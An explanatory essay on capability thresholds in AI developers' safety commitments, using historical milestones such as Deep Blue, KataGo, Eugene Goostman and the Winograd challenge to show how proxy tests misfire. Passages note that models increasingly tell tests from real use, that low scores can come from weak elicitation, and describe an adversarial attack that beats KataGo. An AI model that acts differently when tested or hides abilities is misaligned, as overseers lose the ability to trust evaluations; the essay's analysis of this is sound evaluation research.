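# Capability triggers in AI safety commitments: when narrow systems set them off and general systems escape them

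## What is a conditional safety commitment, and how can its trigger go wrong?

A conditional safety commitment, also known as an if-then commitment, is an AI developer's promise to have certain safeguards in place if a future model has a certain ability. The "if" part is the trigger, which includes both the ability the developer names and how the developer decides whether a model has it. The "then" part may be tighter security, limits on who can use the model, or a pause in development.

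Holden Karnofsky gave an early and detailed account of conditional safety commitments in two papers for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute. He worked on the idea in 2023 with the testing organisation METR and joined the AI company Anthropic in 2025. His Carnegie primer (2024) gives the example of a future model that could coach a novice through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. The developer may offer such a model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that coaching. It must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who steals them can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even store it, which in practice probably means pausing when the warning signs appear.

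Much of the appeal of such a promise is political, because people can support it without first agreeing on when the dangerous ability will arrive, or whether it will. Those who think it is close expect the promise to bring safeguards soon, while those who think it is decades off or will never come expect little more than some testing. But the compromise works only if the trigger fires when the danger arrives. If it fires on harmless models, the sceptics have to accept safeguards that weren't needed, and if a dangerous model doesn't set it off, the people who were worried don't get the safeguards they were promised.

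Karnofsky calls the X a "tripwire", which is roughly what companies call a capability threshold, the level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. A follow-up paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), sets out criteria for a good one. The ability should be part of a plausible account of how harm would come about, and it might emerge fairly soon. The safeguards should be hard enough to need preparation, since an easy one can be added as soon as the risk looks plausible. The damage should be very large, with a real chance of losses above $100 billion or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion. The description should be exact enough to guide the design of a test. The damage criterion rules out fraud, for example, because banks would probably spend more on detection after the first incidents, before the losses grew too large. Of the six candidates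 that remained, two concern chemical and biological weapons (help for amateurs and help for state programmes), two concern cyberattacks, one concerns mass persuasion, and one is the ability to automate or dramatically speed up AI research.

### From one company's policy to law

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates version 1.0 to 19 September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with broadly similar documents. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own frameworks, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The signatories agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without safeguards and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all.

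*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts twelve developers that have published a framework. METR also listed twelve in December 2025 and found capability thresholds in nine of them, so a framework does not always include a trigger. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no published framework at three leading Chinese developers, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek.

Safety commitments began as voluntary policy but now have some legal force. California requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they define and assess their thresholds, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI places a similar requirement on companies that sign it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify* that New York and Illinois have adopted California's model. Developers still write their own thresholds in all these places.

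### Five links, and the errors at each

A conditional safety commitment starts with a feared harm, sets a capability threshold for it, and uses a proxy test for that capability. If the model is then judged to have met the threshold, a response follows. The weapons example shows how each step can fail.

The harm a trigger is meant to prevent is a hypothesis. One such hypothesis is that someone with the right expertise could make certain chemical or biological weapons on a modest budget, but few people have that expertise and very few of those would want to use it this way. An AI adviser as good as a human expert would remove this shortage of expertise. Karnofsky concedes in his primer that the hypothesis could fail for reasons unrelated to AI. Strict enough control of key materials and technologies, such as DNA synthesis, might make the weapons infeasible even with expert help. A trigger based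 only on the AI's ability to give this advice would then fire for a danger that does not exist. The opposite mistake is to overlook a risk, so that no trigger exists for it.

Next, the developer has to define the level of ability that would make the feared harm a realistic risk. Karnofsky gave a rough example in which a malicious user with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep experience in the field would have a better than 10% chance of success with the model's help. Company documents tend to use phrases such as "significantly help" instead, and careful readers can disagree about whether a given model fits them. In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) gave an early warning that the open-ended description of Anthropic's safety levels could make governance uncertain.

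Even a precisely defined capability threshold is only a proxy for risk. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares capability thresholds with two alternatives. Developers could limit the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure, but such a limit can miss a small harmful model and flag a large benign one. Or they could limit the estimated risk itself, measured in expected deaths or economic damage. Risk is the underlying concern, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably. Capability thresholds are a compromise between the two, but they can leave out how people will use the system after release.

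Most of the trouble in this subject starts with the proxy test. A conclusive experiment would give novices some basic equipment and the model, tell them to produce and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a control group, but nobody can run it. Karnofsky's primer therefore ranks substitutes by how closely they resemble that experiment. In one of the closest, participants do laboratory work of similar difficulty on a harmless stand-in, such as a pathogen that does not spread between humans. In a less realistic test, a human expert plays the future model over chat, so that researchers learn which steps novices most need help with and can build quick tests from the transcripts. The least realistic tests are plain questions about chemistry and biology. In 2024 most tests were of this last kind or close to it.

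Those tests are strictly easier than the real task, so only a failure gives a clear result. A model that cannot answer the questions could hardly coach a weapon-maker, but one that answers them all may or may not be able to. Karnofsky proposes a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could in principle run and base a decision on. For example, the model might have to guide an amateur through every step of a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still fail outside the laboratory, but with no harder test available, the developer should arguably assume a strong possibility that it has the dangerous ability.

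A test can also understate or overstate the ability it is meant to measure. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) borrows a definition from philosophy, that a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", and separates competence (having the ability) from performance (showing it). Testers see only performance, and a competent model may perform badly because of clumsy prompts, missing tools or too little further training. Preventing this is called elicitation. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes elicitation harder and means dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. A test overstates ability when a model passes by recalling near-copies of the questions from its training data. This is a narrow shortcut, because the model satisfies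 the test without having the broader ability it was meant to show.

Test theorists use the term *construct validity* for whether a test measures what it claims to measure, an idea that *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) traces to work in psychology from 1955 onwards. The "construct" is what testers care about but cannot observe directly, in this case the ability to coach a novice. They observe a score instead, and somebody has to check the assumption that the score reflects the construct. For instance, if a model recognises a benchmark and looks up the answer key, part of the score measures its skill at looking things up.

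*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) draws a parallel with self-driving cars. A company can count exactly how often its self-driving system disengages, but that count may not show whether the car is safe. The checks for AI tests are fairly well understood. The scoring guide in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) covers whether the researchers precisely defined what they were measuring, whether other measures of it agree, whether the test separates it from neighbouring abilities, and whether anyone ruled out memorisation. A biology quiz alone would probably fail most of these checks.

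Someone then has to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's experience with its biology threshold is the best documented case. In May 2025 the company switched on its stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. When it announced version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that by February 2026 its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily. The company could therefore no longer argue strongly that risks were low, but the test results weren't enough to show that they were high, a situation it called a "zone of ambiguity". It had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are out before they finish. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single risk line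 that a model would visibly cross.

The response can fail if safeguards arrive late, users bypass them with prompts, or the company rewrites the promise. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in the same February revision, and the Future of Life Institute counts OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that have weakened or voided similar pledges. Zhu traced changes to existing commitments across framework revisions and found that 75% of them weakened, removed or relocated the commitment.

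A burdensome response also distorts the decision about whether its trigger has been met. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund relay the company's own argument that attaching a very burdensome consequence to a threshold gave it a reason not to declare the threshold met. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, but maintains that the company made no unreasonable calls. His account of the pressure is easier to believe because it is an admission against interest, but outsiders cannot check his claim about the calls.

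### Narrow does not mean harmless

A narrow system is strong at one task or a small family of tasks and weak outside it. A general system handles many kinds of task, including ones nobody built it for. The line between them is blurry because the abilities of today's general systems are uneven, or "jagged", as Bengio and colleagues call them. These systems succeed at some difficult tasks but fail at simpler ones, such as counting the objects in a picture.

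A trigger set off by a narrow system has not necessarily gone wrong. The weapons trigger exists to prevent a harm, so a system's breadth matters only as far as the harm requires it. The framework of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, mentions biological design tools, which are specialised programs for designing things like proteins. Such a tool might help an expert design something worse than nature has produced, even if it couldn't hold a conversation. If it set off a trigger about novel biological weapons, the trigger would have worked. A cyber trigger would also have worked if it were set off by a system that could only find exploitable flaws in software at great speed. Karnofsky's cyber tripwire requires a dramatic acceleration in finding or exploiting such flaws, but it doesn't require the system to be good at anything else.

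Other harms do require broad ability. Replacing a human AI researcher means choosing questions, writing code, running experiments and noticing when a result looks wrong, so a system that excels only at short coding problems would be a poor substitute. Coaching a novice through building a weapon also takes more than book knowledge. One of Karnofsky's suggested test items has the model look at a photograph of a participant's half-finished work and diagnose what went wrong. A trigger based only on a knowledge quiz would be set off by a model that knows the facts but can't make this kind of diagnosis, even though it lacks the dangerous ability.

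What counts, then, is whether the danger is present and whether the trigger fires. That leaves four possible outcomes.

| | Trigger fires | Trigger does not fire |
|---|---|---|
| **Danger present** | Justified firing | Missed danger |
| **Danger absent** | False alarm | Correct silence |

Missing a danger is much worse than raising a false alarm, because it could lead to a catastrophe on the scale that Karnofsky's criteria describe. A false alarm costs money, causes delay, and damages the company's credibility somewhat. Karnofsky worries that a company that slowed down on ambiguous evidence would mostly look as if it were crying wolf. It still makes sense to accept several false alarms to avoid one missed danger, and Karnofsky's primer recommends doing so with a buffer, where the safeguards start when tests suggest that a model is getting near the threshold. The designers know in advance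 that a buffer will sometimes start the safeguards for a model that is still harmless.

It can be hard to classify a case. Anthropic's May 2025 decision was either a justified firing of the trigger or a false alarm. More than nine months later, after a randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

### What a passed test is worth

Some arithmetic helps here. The numbers that follow are invented. Imagine 1,000 AI systems, of which one in ten is dangerous, and a test that 95% of the dangerous systems pass and 20% of the harmless ones. It looks like a good test. Of the 100 dangerous systems, 95 pass. Of the 900 harmless systems, 180 pass. The chance that a system which passes is dangerous is therefore

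95 / (95 + 180) ≈ 35%.

Nearly two out of three firings are false alarms, because harmless systems are so much more common than dangerous ones. A fail is a much more reliable result, since only 5 of the 725 systems that fail (under 1%) are dangerous.

The result depends on the starting proportion, which statisticians call the base rate. If one system in a hundred were dangerous, the same test would give a figure below 5%. If half were, it would give about 83%. So the same score can indicate a low probability of danger in one year and a high probability a few years later, when more of the systems under test are capable of harm. A trigger set at a fixed score does not adjust for this change.

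Now suppose that developers start to train their systems for the test. The training teaches the test's particular kind of question and leaves the dangerous ability where it was, so that 60% of harmless systems now pass. That makes 540 of them, and the chance that a pass means danger falls to

95 / (95 + 540) ≈ 15%.

The test has not changed by a single question, and a pass now carries less than half the information it did. (If the training had conveyed the real ability, the systems would have become dangerous, and their passes would be correct.)

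Weak elicitation, by contrast, makes the test miss dangerous systems. If poor prompting lets only 60% of the dangerous systems in the original test show what they can do, the number missed rises from 5 to 40, and the chance that a system that doesn't set off the trigger is dangerous rises from under 1% to about 5%. For a trigger meant to prevent catastrophes, this is probably the worse of the two changes, but it is much harder to notice because the trigger doesn't fire and nobody investigates.

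The drop from 35% to 15% is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. When nobody is aiming for a high score, the main way to get one is to have the ability being tested, so score and ability rise together. Once people are rewarded for the score itself, they find easier ways to raise it. Even without cheating, scores can rise through practice on similar problems, or because test questions leak onto the public web and from there into training data.

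Developers want high scores on public coding and mathematics benchmarks, but they have no reason to seek a high score on a weapons test that would oblige them to pause. False alarms caused by Goodhart's law should therefore be most common where a trigger uses a popular benchmark. On tests that only a safety team runs, developers have an incentive to score low, and a tester can get a low score without fraud by stopping the elicitation early. Karnofsky also applies the word "goodharting" to the "then" part of a commitment, where staff who think a safeguard is unreasonable work hard to satisfy its letter and lose sight of its purpose.

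## Which AI milestones fell to narrow systems?

Long before AI companies wrote safety frameworks, researchers named tasks that they thought only a broadly intelligent machine could do. Such a prediction works much like a capability trigger, because it treats visible success at a task as evidence of an ability that can't be observed directly. Researchers made these predictions about chess, Go, a five-minute conversation and a quiz about pronouns. In each case a system did the task without the broader ability, but the systems succeeded in different ways, and a change that fixed one test would not have fixed the next.

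### Chess: enough search

Near the end of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no chess program would ever be able to beat every player. A program that good, he thought, would have general intelligence and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. He based his guess on the work of Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and chess champion, who had written that experts choose moves mostly by recognising familiar kinds of position and calculate ahead much less than a computer does. Hearst argued that programs without this kind of perception would never match the best players.

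In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games, mainly by calculating ahead. It followed a branching tree of its own possible moves, the replies to each, and so on, then scored the positions at the ends of the branches. Its engineers wrote the scoring formula, using what chess books recommend and adding terms to cover the known weaknesses of chess computers. The program then worked backwards from the scores, assuming each side would pick its best move, and played the move with the best guaranteed score. It used 480 purpose-built chess chips to examine about 200 million positions a second.

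Deep Blue's abilities were no use outside chess, and they hardly amounted to knowing about chess. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis pointed out that Deep Blue could not say what checkmate was, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. Davis was writing after Kasparov beat the machine in 1996. He thought Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game to work out where the machine was weak, and that Hofstadter was therefore right about the importance of abstraction, though not about chess. That advantage was not enough for Kasparov to win the rematch a year later.

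Hofstadter thought a computer would never become chess champion. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had made the opposite mistake, predicting in 1957 that one would within ten years. In The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times report from February 1996, Simon explained that he had expected a program to succeed by being selective about which moves to consider, and had not foreseen that brute force would do it. Both men had assumed that a machine would need to play roughly as people do. In the same report, Hofstadter said his view of chess had changed: "My God, I used to think chess required thought." He compared Deep Blue to an aircraft, which flies without flapping its wings.

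Simon was willing to call what Deep Blue did thinking, while the philosopher John Searle compared the machine to a pocket calculator. For a safety trigger, it doesn't matter who was right, because a program that can only choose chess moves can do no harm outside chess. If someone in 1979 had promised safeguards against general machine intelligence once a computer beat the world champion, Deep Blue's win in 1997 would have set off a false alarm. The test was excellent because it was hard and public, nobody could pass it by memorising the answers, and Deep Blue really was as good at chess as its result suggested. The mistake was the earlier belief that chess at this level required general intelligence, which a better test could not have corrected.

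### Go: superhuman, with a hole

In the 1996 report, Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, wondered what "the new arbitrary measure" would be after chess. He suggested Go, or filling in a tax return without getting audited. The next measure was Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. It has far too many possible positions for Deep Blue's approach to work well. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one.

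AlphaGo also searched ahead, but it relied mostly on neural networks where Deep Blue had relied on handwritten chess knowledge. One network picked out promising moves so that the search could ignore the rest, and another estimated who was winning. They learned first from human games and then from games the program played against itself. AlphaGo's search was fairly close to the selective search that Simon had expected in chess.

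AlphaGo could only play Go, so if its win had set off a trigger meant for general intelligence, that would have been another false alarm. Its method spread beyond Go, however. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researcher Marc Lanctot recalls how people tried AlphaGo on other problems, not just games. There was therefore some reason to treat the match as a sign that self-taught systems were about to spread, even though AlphaGo itself was harmless.

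Later experiments found that programs of this type have unexpected weaknesses even at Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, a similarly designed program that was the strongest then available to the public. The researchers trained an adversary program by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary had access to the output of KataGo's network for any position, but not to the network's internal workings. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

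KataGo's strength depends on how much it searches, measured in "visits" per move. At 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best humans, but the adversary beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. The adversary won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

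The adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from its games and, without computer help, used it to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose.

KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary lost all 50 of its games against one of the updated versions, but after further training it won 47% at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023, which had had over twice as much training from ring positions. A new ring attack beat it in 65% of games at 4,096 visits. The second was nine rounds of training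 in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. A fresh adversary, trained with under 5% of the defender's computing power, then won 81% of games at 512 visits. The third used a different type of neural network from KataGo's, and ring attacks beat that too. The researchers suspect that these programs are vulnerable because they learn only from games against themselves, and so rarely meet an opponent who plays strangely.

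"Superhuman at Go" turned out to mean only that the program beats people who play sensible Go. If someone had written a trigger as "a model that defeats the best existing Go program", the adversary would have set it off by beating KataGo, although it loses to amateurs. When a trigger measures a model against another AI system, the model can set it off by exploiting that system's worst weakness. KataGo still beats nearly everybody despite its weakness, and a dangerous system could be just as effective in normal use while making blunders that look silly to its testers.

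### Conversation: a loose pass rule

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. On 7 June 2014 the University of Reading held such a contest at the Royal Society in London and announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed. *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history*, the university's 2014 release, describes a contest with 30 judges, five programs and five-minute conversations, in which a program passed if judges mistook it for a human more than 30% of the time. Goostman fooled ten judges, or 33%.

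Goostman posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa. Its creator, Vladimir Veselov, explained that a boy of that age could claim to know anything, yet gaps in his knowledge would seem reasonable. The boy's imperfect English helped excuse other failings. The program used techniques from ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot. It gave stock replies to keywords, repeated the judge's own words with the pronouns changed, and made vague attempts to change the subject. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, the program replied that it couldn't choose right now and asked where he was from. It also said that a camel has "something between 2 and 4" legs.

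The 30% rule comes from Turing's prediction that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling the machine from the human after five minutes. *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) explains that this was a forecast of progress, not the standard for passing, which was that judges should do no better than chance over a long and open conversation. Goostman's judges identified it correctly about two times in three. They held both conversations within the same five minutes, which one judge estimated left time for four or five exchanges with each partner.

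A threshold of 30% and a panel of 30 judges also leave a lot to luck. Nine fooled judges would have been exactly 30%, which is not more than 30%, so a single judge decided the matter. Suppose that a program's true rate of fooling people is 25%. It would still fool ten or more judges out of 30 about 20% of the time. If five such programs enter, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one of them passes is

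1 − 0.80⁵ ≈ 67%.

The organizers would then announce a historic success two times out of three, even though no entrant met the standard. Any trigger with a small test, a fixed pass mark and many attempts has the same problem.

Goostman's pass was plainly a false alarm as evidence of human-like intelligence. Even Veselov did not regard the program as a leap forward for AI, according to RUSSOFT's *Did ‘Eugene Goostman’ Pass the Turing Test?* (2014). Kevin Warwick, who organised the contest, gave a different reason to care about the result, that criminals could use programs that pass for people. The test made more sense as a measure of that danger, because a fraudster's program doesn't need to converse well on every subject if a third of strangers trust it for five minutes. But fraud also requires persuading someone to hand over money or a password, which the contest at the Royal Society did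 not test.

### Common sense: leftover cues and a close substitute

Davis, who had listed the things Deep Blue couldn't do, later helped develop a test that was supposed to be much harder to pass by a trick. Hector Levesque proposed the test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, in 2010 as a replacement for the Turing test, and developed it with Davis and Leora Morgenstern. In the best-known item, the test-taker must say what "it" refers to in the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large." If "large" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase.

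Every item has a twin that differs by a word or two and has the opposite answer. A rule such as "choose the noun mentioned last" is therefore right for one twin and wrong for the other, so it scores 50% overall. The designers also tried to exclude items that a computer could solve from word frequencies. In one item they rejected, a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast. A computer could choose the racecar because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. People get about 95% of the items right without noticing that there was anything to work out. It seemed reasonable to suppose that a machine would need the same everyday knowledge about objects and people that humans use.

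At the only Winograd Schema Challenge contest, in 2016, the best of six systems scored 58% on a related set of pronoun questions. On the original items, the first score above chance was 57.1%, in 2018, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). In May 2019 a system reached 72.5%, and in November another reached 90.1%. Davis, Morgenstern and three colleagues later concluded in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan et al., 2022) that the test was natural for people and easy to mark, but was not an adequate test of common sense.

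The system that reached 90.1% was a version of RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in missing words in a large amount of text. Its developers then trained it further on WinoGrande, a collection of about 40,000 questions in the Winograd format that they had paid online workers to write. The format's original designers had deliberately provided no training set, because they saw no point in teaching a program to solve these puzzles in particular.

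Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, retrained this model and examined where its score came from. It got 89.7% on the original items, but only 79.4% when credit required answering both twins correctly, against 25% for guessing. They then deleted the two nouns from each sentence, which left fragments like "doesn't fit into because it is too large". These fragments don't contain enough information to answer the question, yet the model still picked the right noun 60.7% of the time, so some statistical cues had evidently survived the designers' precautions. The model even got both versions of the trophy item right with "trophy" and "suitcase" deleted, probably because this famous example had appeared in the training text.

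These cues explain only part of the result, since they lift the score about 11 points above chance and the full sentences lift it about 40. Training on the close substitute probably contributed more. Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that language models had essentially no common sense before this training seems too strong. They base it on WinoGrande, where every model they tried fell below chance under the stricter scoring without the training. But on the original items, the best of these models got both twins right 57.6% of the time without it, and 54.8% after the removal of items that other researchers had flagged as solvable by word association.

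If the challenge had been used as a trigger for machines with common sense, it would have set off a false alarm in November 2019. Kocijan and colleagues point out that a model trained this way may be able to use the fact that small things fit into large containers only to answer pronoun questions, and not to follow a story or plan how to load a van. They also admit that they had assumed a machine must do a task the way people do, an error Simon and Hofstadter had made about chess.

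Several people had predicted this. Hofstadter wrote to Davis in February 2011 that the prize would attract engineers with "clever tricks" for one narrow kind of question, who would not address the problem of understanding. Ed Hovy, a language researcher, thought a smart graduate student could probably crack the test, and Vid Kocijan, who built the 72.5% system, was a graduate student. At a conference in 2012, Craig Boutilier asked the designers whether, if a system passed, they would believe on that evidence alone that it was intelligent. Anyone who writes a safety trigger could ask the same question in advance, with very little effort.

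Others had suggested requiring systems to explain their answers. The Winograd designers left this out because they had no clear way to mark an explanation, and they suspect they would otherwise now be writing about the difficulties of marking. Safety triggers face the same trade-off between exact marking and measuring the underlying ability. Karnofsky wants a tripwire exact enough to guide the design of a test, but the Winograd designers found that systems can often learn to pass exactly marked tests without much of that ability.

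### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives a general account of what happened with the pronoun questions. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. One image classifier recognised cows by the grass around them and failed on pictures of cows elsewhere. Another seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but did much worse on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to tell which hospital a scan came from, partly from a metal marker in the image, and this helped it predict pneumonia because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals.

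The researchers sort rules by how widely they work. Many rules fit the training data, fewer also work on new examples from the same source, and fewer still work when the source changes. Shortcuts fail only in the last case. In a small demonstration, the researchers trained a network to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but could only guess once the shapes moved, because it had learned the positions and ignored the shapes. Either position or shape was enough to tell stars from moons in the training pictures.

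Machine learning researchers usually test a system on data set aside at random. Such a test can't expose a shortcut, because the set-aside data contain the same accidental patterns as the rest. Geirhos and colleagues add that much larger datasets usually contain them too. To expose a shortcut, a tester has to change something that should make no difference to a system with the real ability, or remove something that such a system would need. Elazar and colleagues used the second method when they deleted the nouns.

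KataGo's trouble with rings is similar, because its way of judging whether stones are safe works in the games it usually plays but fails in unusual ones. Goostman's shortcuts were not learned but written by its programmers to suit the rules of the contest. Deep Blue had no shortcut in this sense. It played real chess against the strongest opponent available, so a more varied chess test would have shown the same strength, and the designers of a chess trigger would have been just as wrong.

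### A selected sample

People remember these stories because the outcome was a surprise, so the stories don't show that most milestones are bad proxies. In 1996 the AI researcher Drew McDermott told his introductory class that computers were many years away from challenging the best chess players. He recounts this in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997) because Deep Blue proved him wrong a year later. People seldom retell forecasts that come true. Levy (1997) reviewed two decades of predictions about computer chess and found some that were almost right. Expert opinion was also never as united as the story of Hofstadter's prediction suggests, since Davis thought the prediction far-fetched when he first read it in 1979.

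The same is true of tests, since Davis had collected 157 benchmarks for common sense by the time of the Winograd post-mortem, and hardly any of them have had this much scrutiny. The famous cases are good evidence of how a proxy can fail, but not of how often it happens. A designer would need that rate to replace the invented 20% in the earlier arithmetic with a real number.

The period these cases come from also biases them. No dangerous general system existed in 1997, 2014, 2016 or 2019, so any trigger meant to detect one that fired in those years was a false alarm, and no trigger could have failed to fire when there was a real danger. The people involved were also trying to pass, which is when Goodhart's law distorts results most. A company, by contrast, has reason to hope that its model fails a weapons test.

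In a 2023 interview, excerpted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, Hofstadter described Deep Blue's win, the Go programs, better translation and then fluent answers to hard questions as one accelerating series, in which goals he had thought unreachable "started toppling". In 1996 he had dismissed the chess result as relevant only to chess. By 2023 he found the whole series terrifying, and said that AI might overtake people within five years or twenty, but that he had no idea when.

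## Did general-purpose models change the pattern?

Deep Blue, AlphaGo and Eugene Goostman could each do only one thing. Since about 2024, general-purpose language models have passed many famous tests, and people also use these models to write software, translate documents and answer everyday questions. That wider usefulness doesn't by itself make the tests better evidence of general ability.

### The Mathematical Olympiad, 2024 and 2025

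The International Mathematical Olympiad allows a fairly direct comparison, because specialised systems attempted its problems in 2024 and general models did so in 2025. In this yearly contest, school students have two sessions of four and a half hours to write proofs for six hard problems worth seven points each. About 8% of contestants win gold (Google DeepMind, 2025).

The 2024 attempt, which Google DeepMind announced in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), used AlphaGeometry 2 for geometry and AlphaProof for the other problems. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's latest AI models might bring us one step closer* describes AlphaProof as a language model combined with AlphaZero, a learning method that DeepMind had already applied to chess and Go. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in a formal language so that a computer could check every step.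 Together, the two systems scored 28 points, one short of the gold threshold, which 58 of the 609 students reached.

A year later, an advanced version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, scored 35 points, exactly that year's cutoff for a gold medal according to Notebookcheck's *Google DeepMind's Gemini earns gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025). An OpenAI model got the same score and missed the same problem, as Willison (2025) noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*.

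| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (2024) | Gemini Deep Think (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Score and gold mark | 28 (gold at 29) | 35 (gold at 35) |
| Input | Formal language | The official problem text |
| Time | Several days | The students' 4.5-hour sessions |
| Human help | Experts translated the problems | No translation |

The score rose by the value of a single problem, which hardly reflects how much had changed. A trigger worded as "wins a gold medal" would have been met in 2025 but not in 2024, separating the general system from the specialised ones by only one point. With slightly better luck, the 2024 pair would have met it too, even though they couldn't read the questions. The gold mark also depends on the difficulty of the problems and the strength of the students, neither of which has anything to do with AI.

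The conditions were more informative than the score, because Gemini's developers didn't need experts to prepare its input and the model used methods that also work on questions outside mathematics. It may still have been less general than the Gemini product, since Willison calls it a "custom research model".

### ARC-AGI and the price of a score

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to measure how well a system adapts to unfamiliar tasks. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Because the rule changes between puzzles, memorised answers should help little. Most people find the puzzles easy, but language models did very badly on them for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, a far more capable model, scored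 5% in 2024.

In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on 100 puzzles that the organisers had kept unpublished. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the model used six samples per puzzle for this score, and that it reached 87.5% with 1,024 samples and about 172 times the computing power. A person costs about $5 per puzzle, and ARC Prize later estimated that the smaller run cost $26 per puzzle and the larger one $4,560.

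ARC Prize had set 85% as the score for its grand prize, which also required an efficient open-source solution. A capability trigger set at 85% would have fired for o3 on the larger budget but not on the smaller one, so a trigger based on such a test has to state how much the testers will spend.

OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. The rules allowed this, since those puzzles are meant for training, but ARC Prize had not tested a version trained without them and couldn't say how much they had helped. Chollet still called the result a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. He did not think o3 had general intelligence, partly because it failed some very easy puzzles. Even on the larger budget, it missed about 9% of the public puzzles.

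ARC Prize also says that a large ensemble of low-compute entries from its own contest could score 81% on another hidden set of puzzles, which is between o3's two scores. The contestants had built those programs for ARC puzzles, whereas o3 could also write code and discuss history. A score of around 80% therefore doesn't show whether it came from a general model or a collection of puzzle-solvers.

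The organisation responded by making harder tests. It expected o3 to score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format, and a smart person to score over 95% without training. In July 2025 AI systems were still far below people on it, according to Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025). By 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, for the best score before 2027 was 96.5%, with half of the forecasts between 94.4% and 98.3%. Such high and closely grouped forecasts suggest that ARC-AGI-2 had little room left to separate the best systems. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions.

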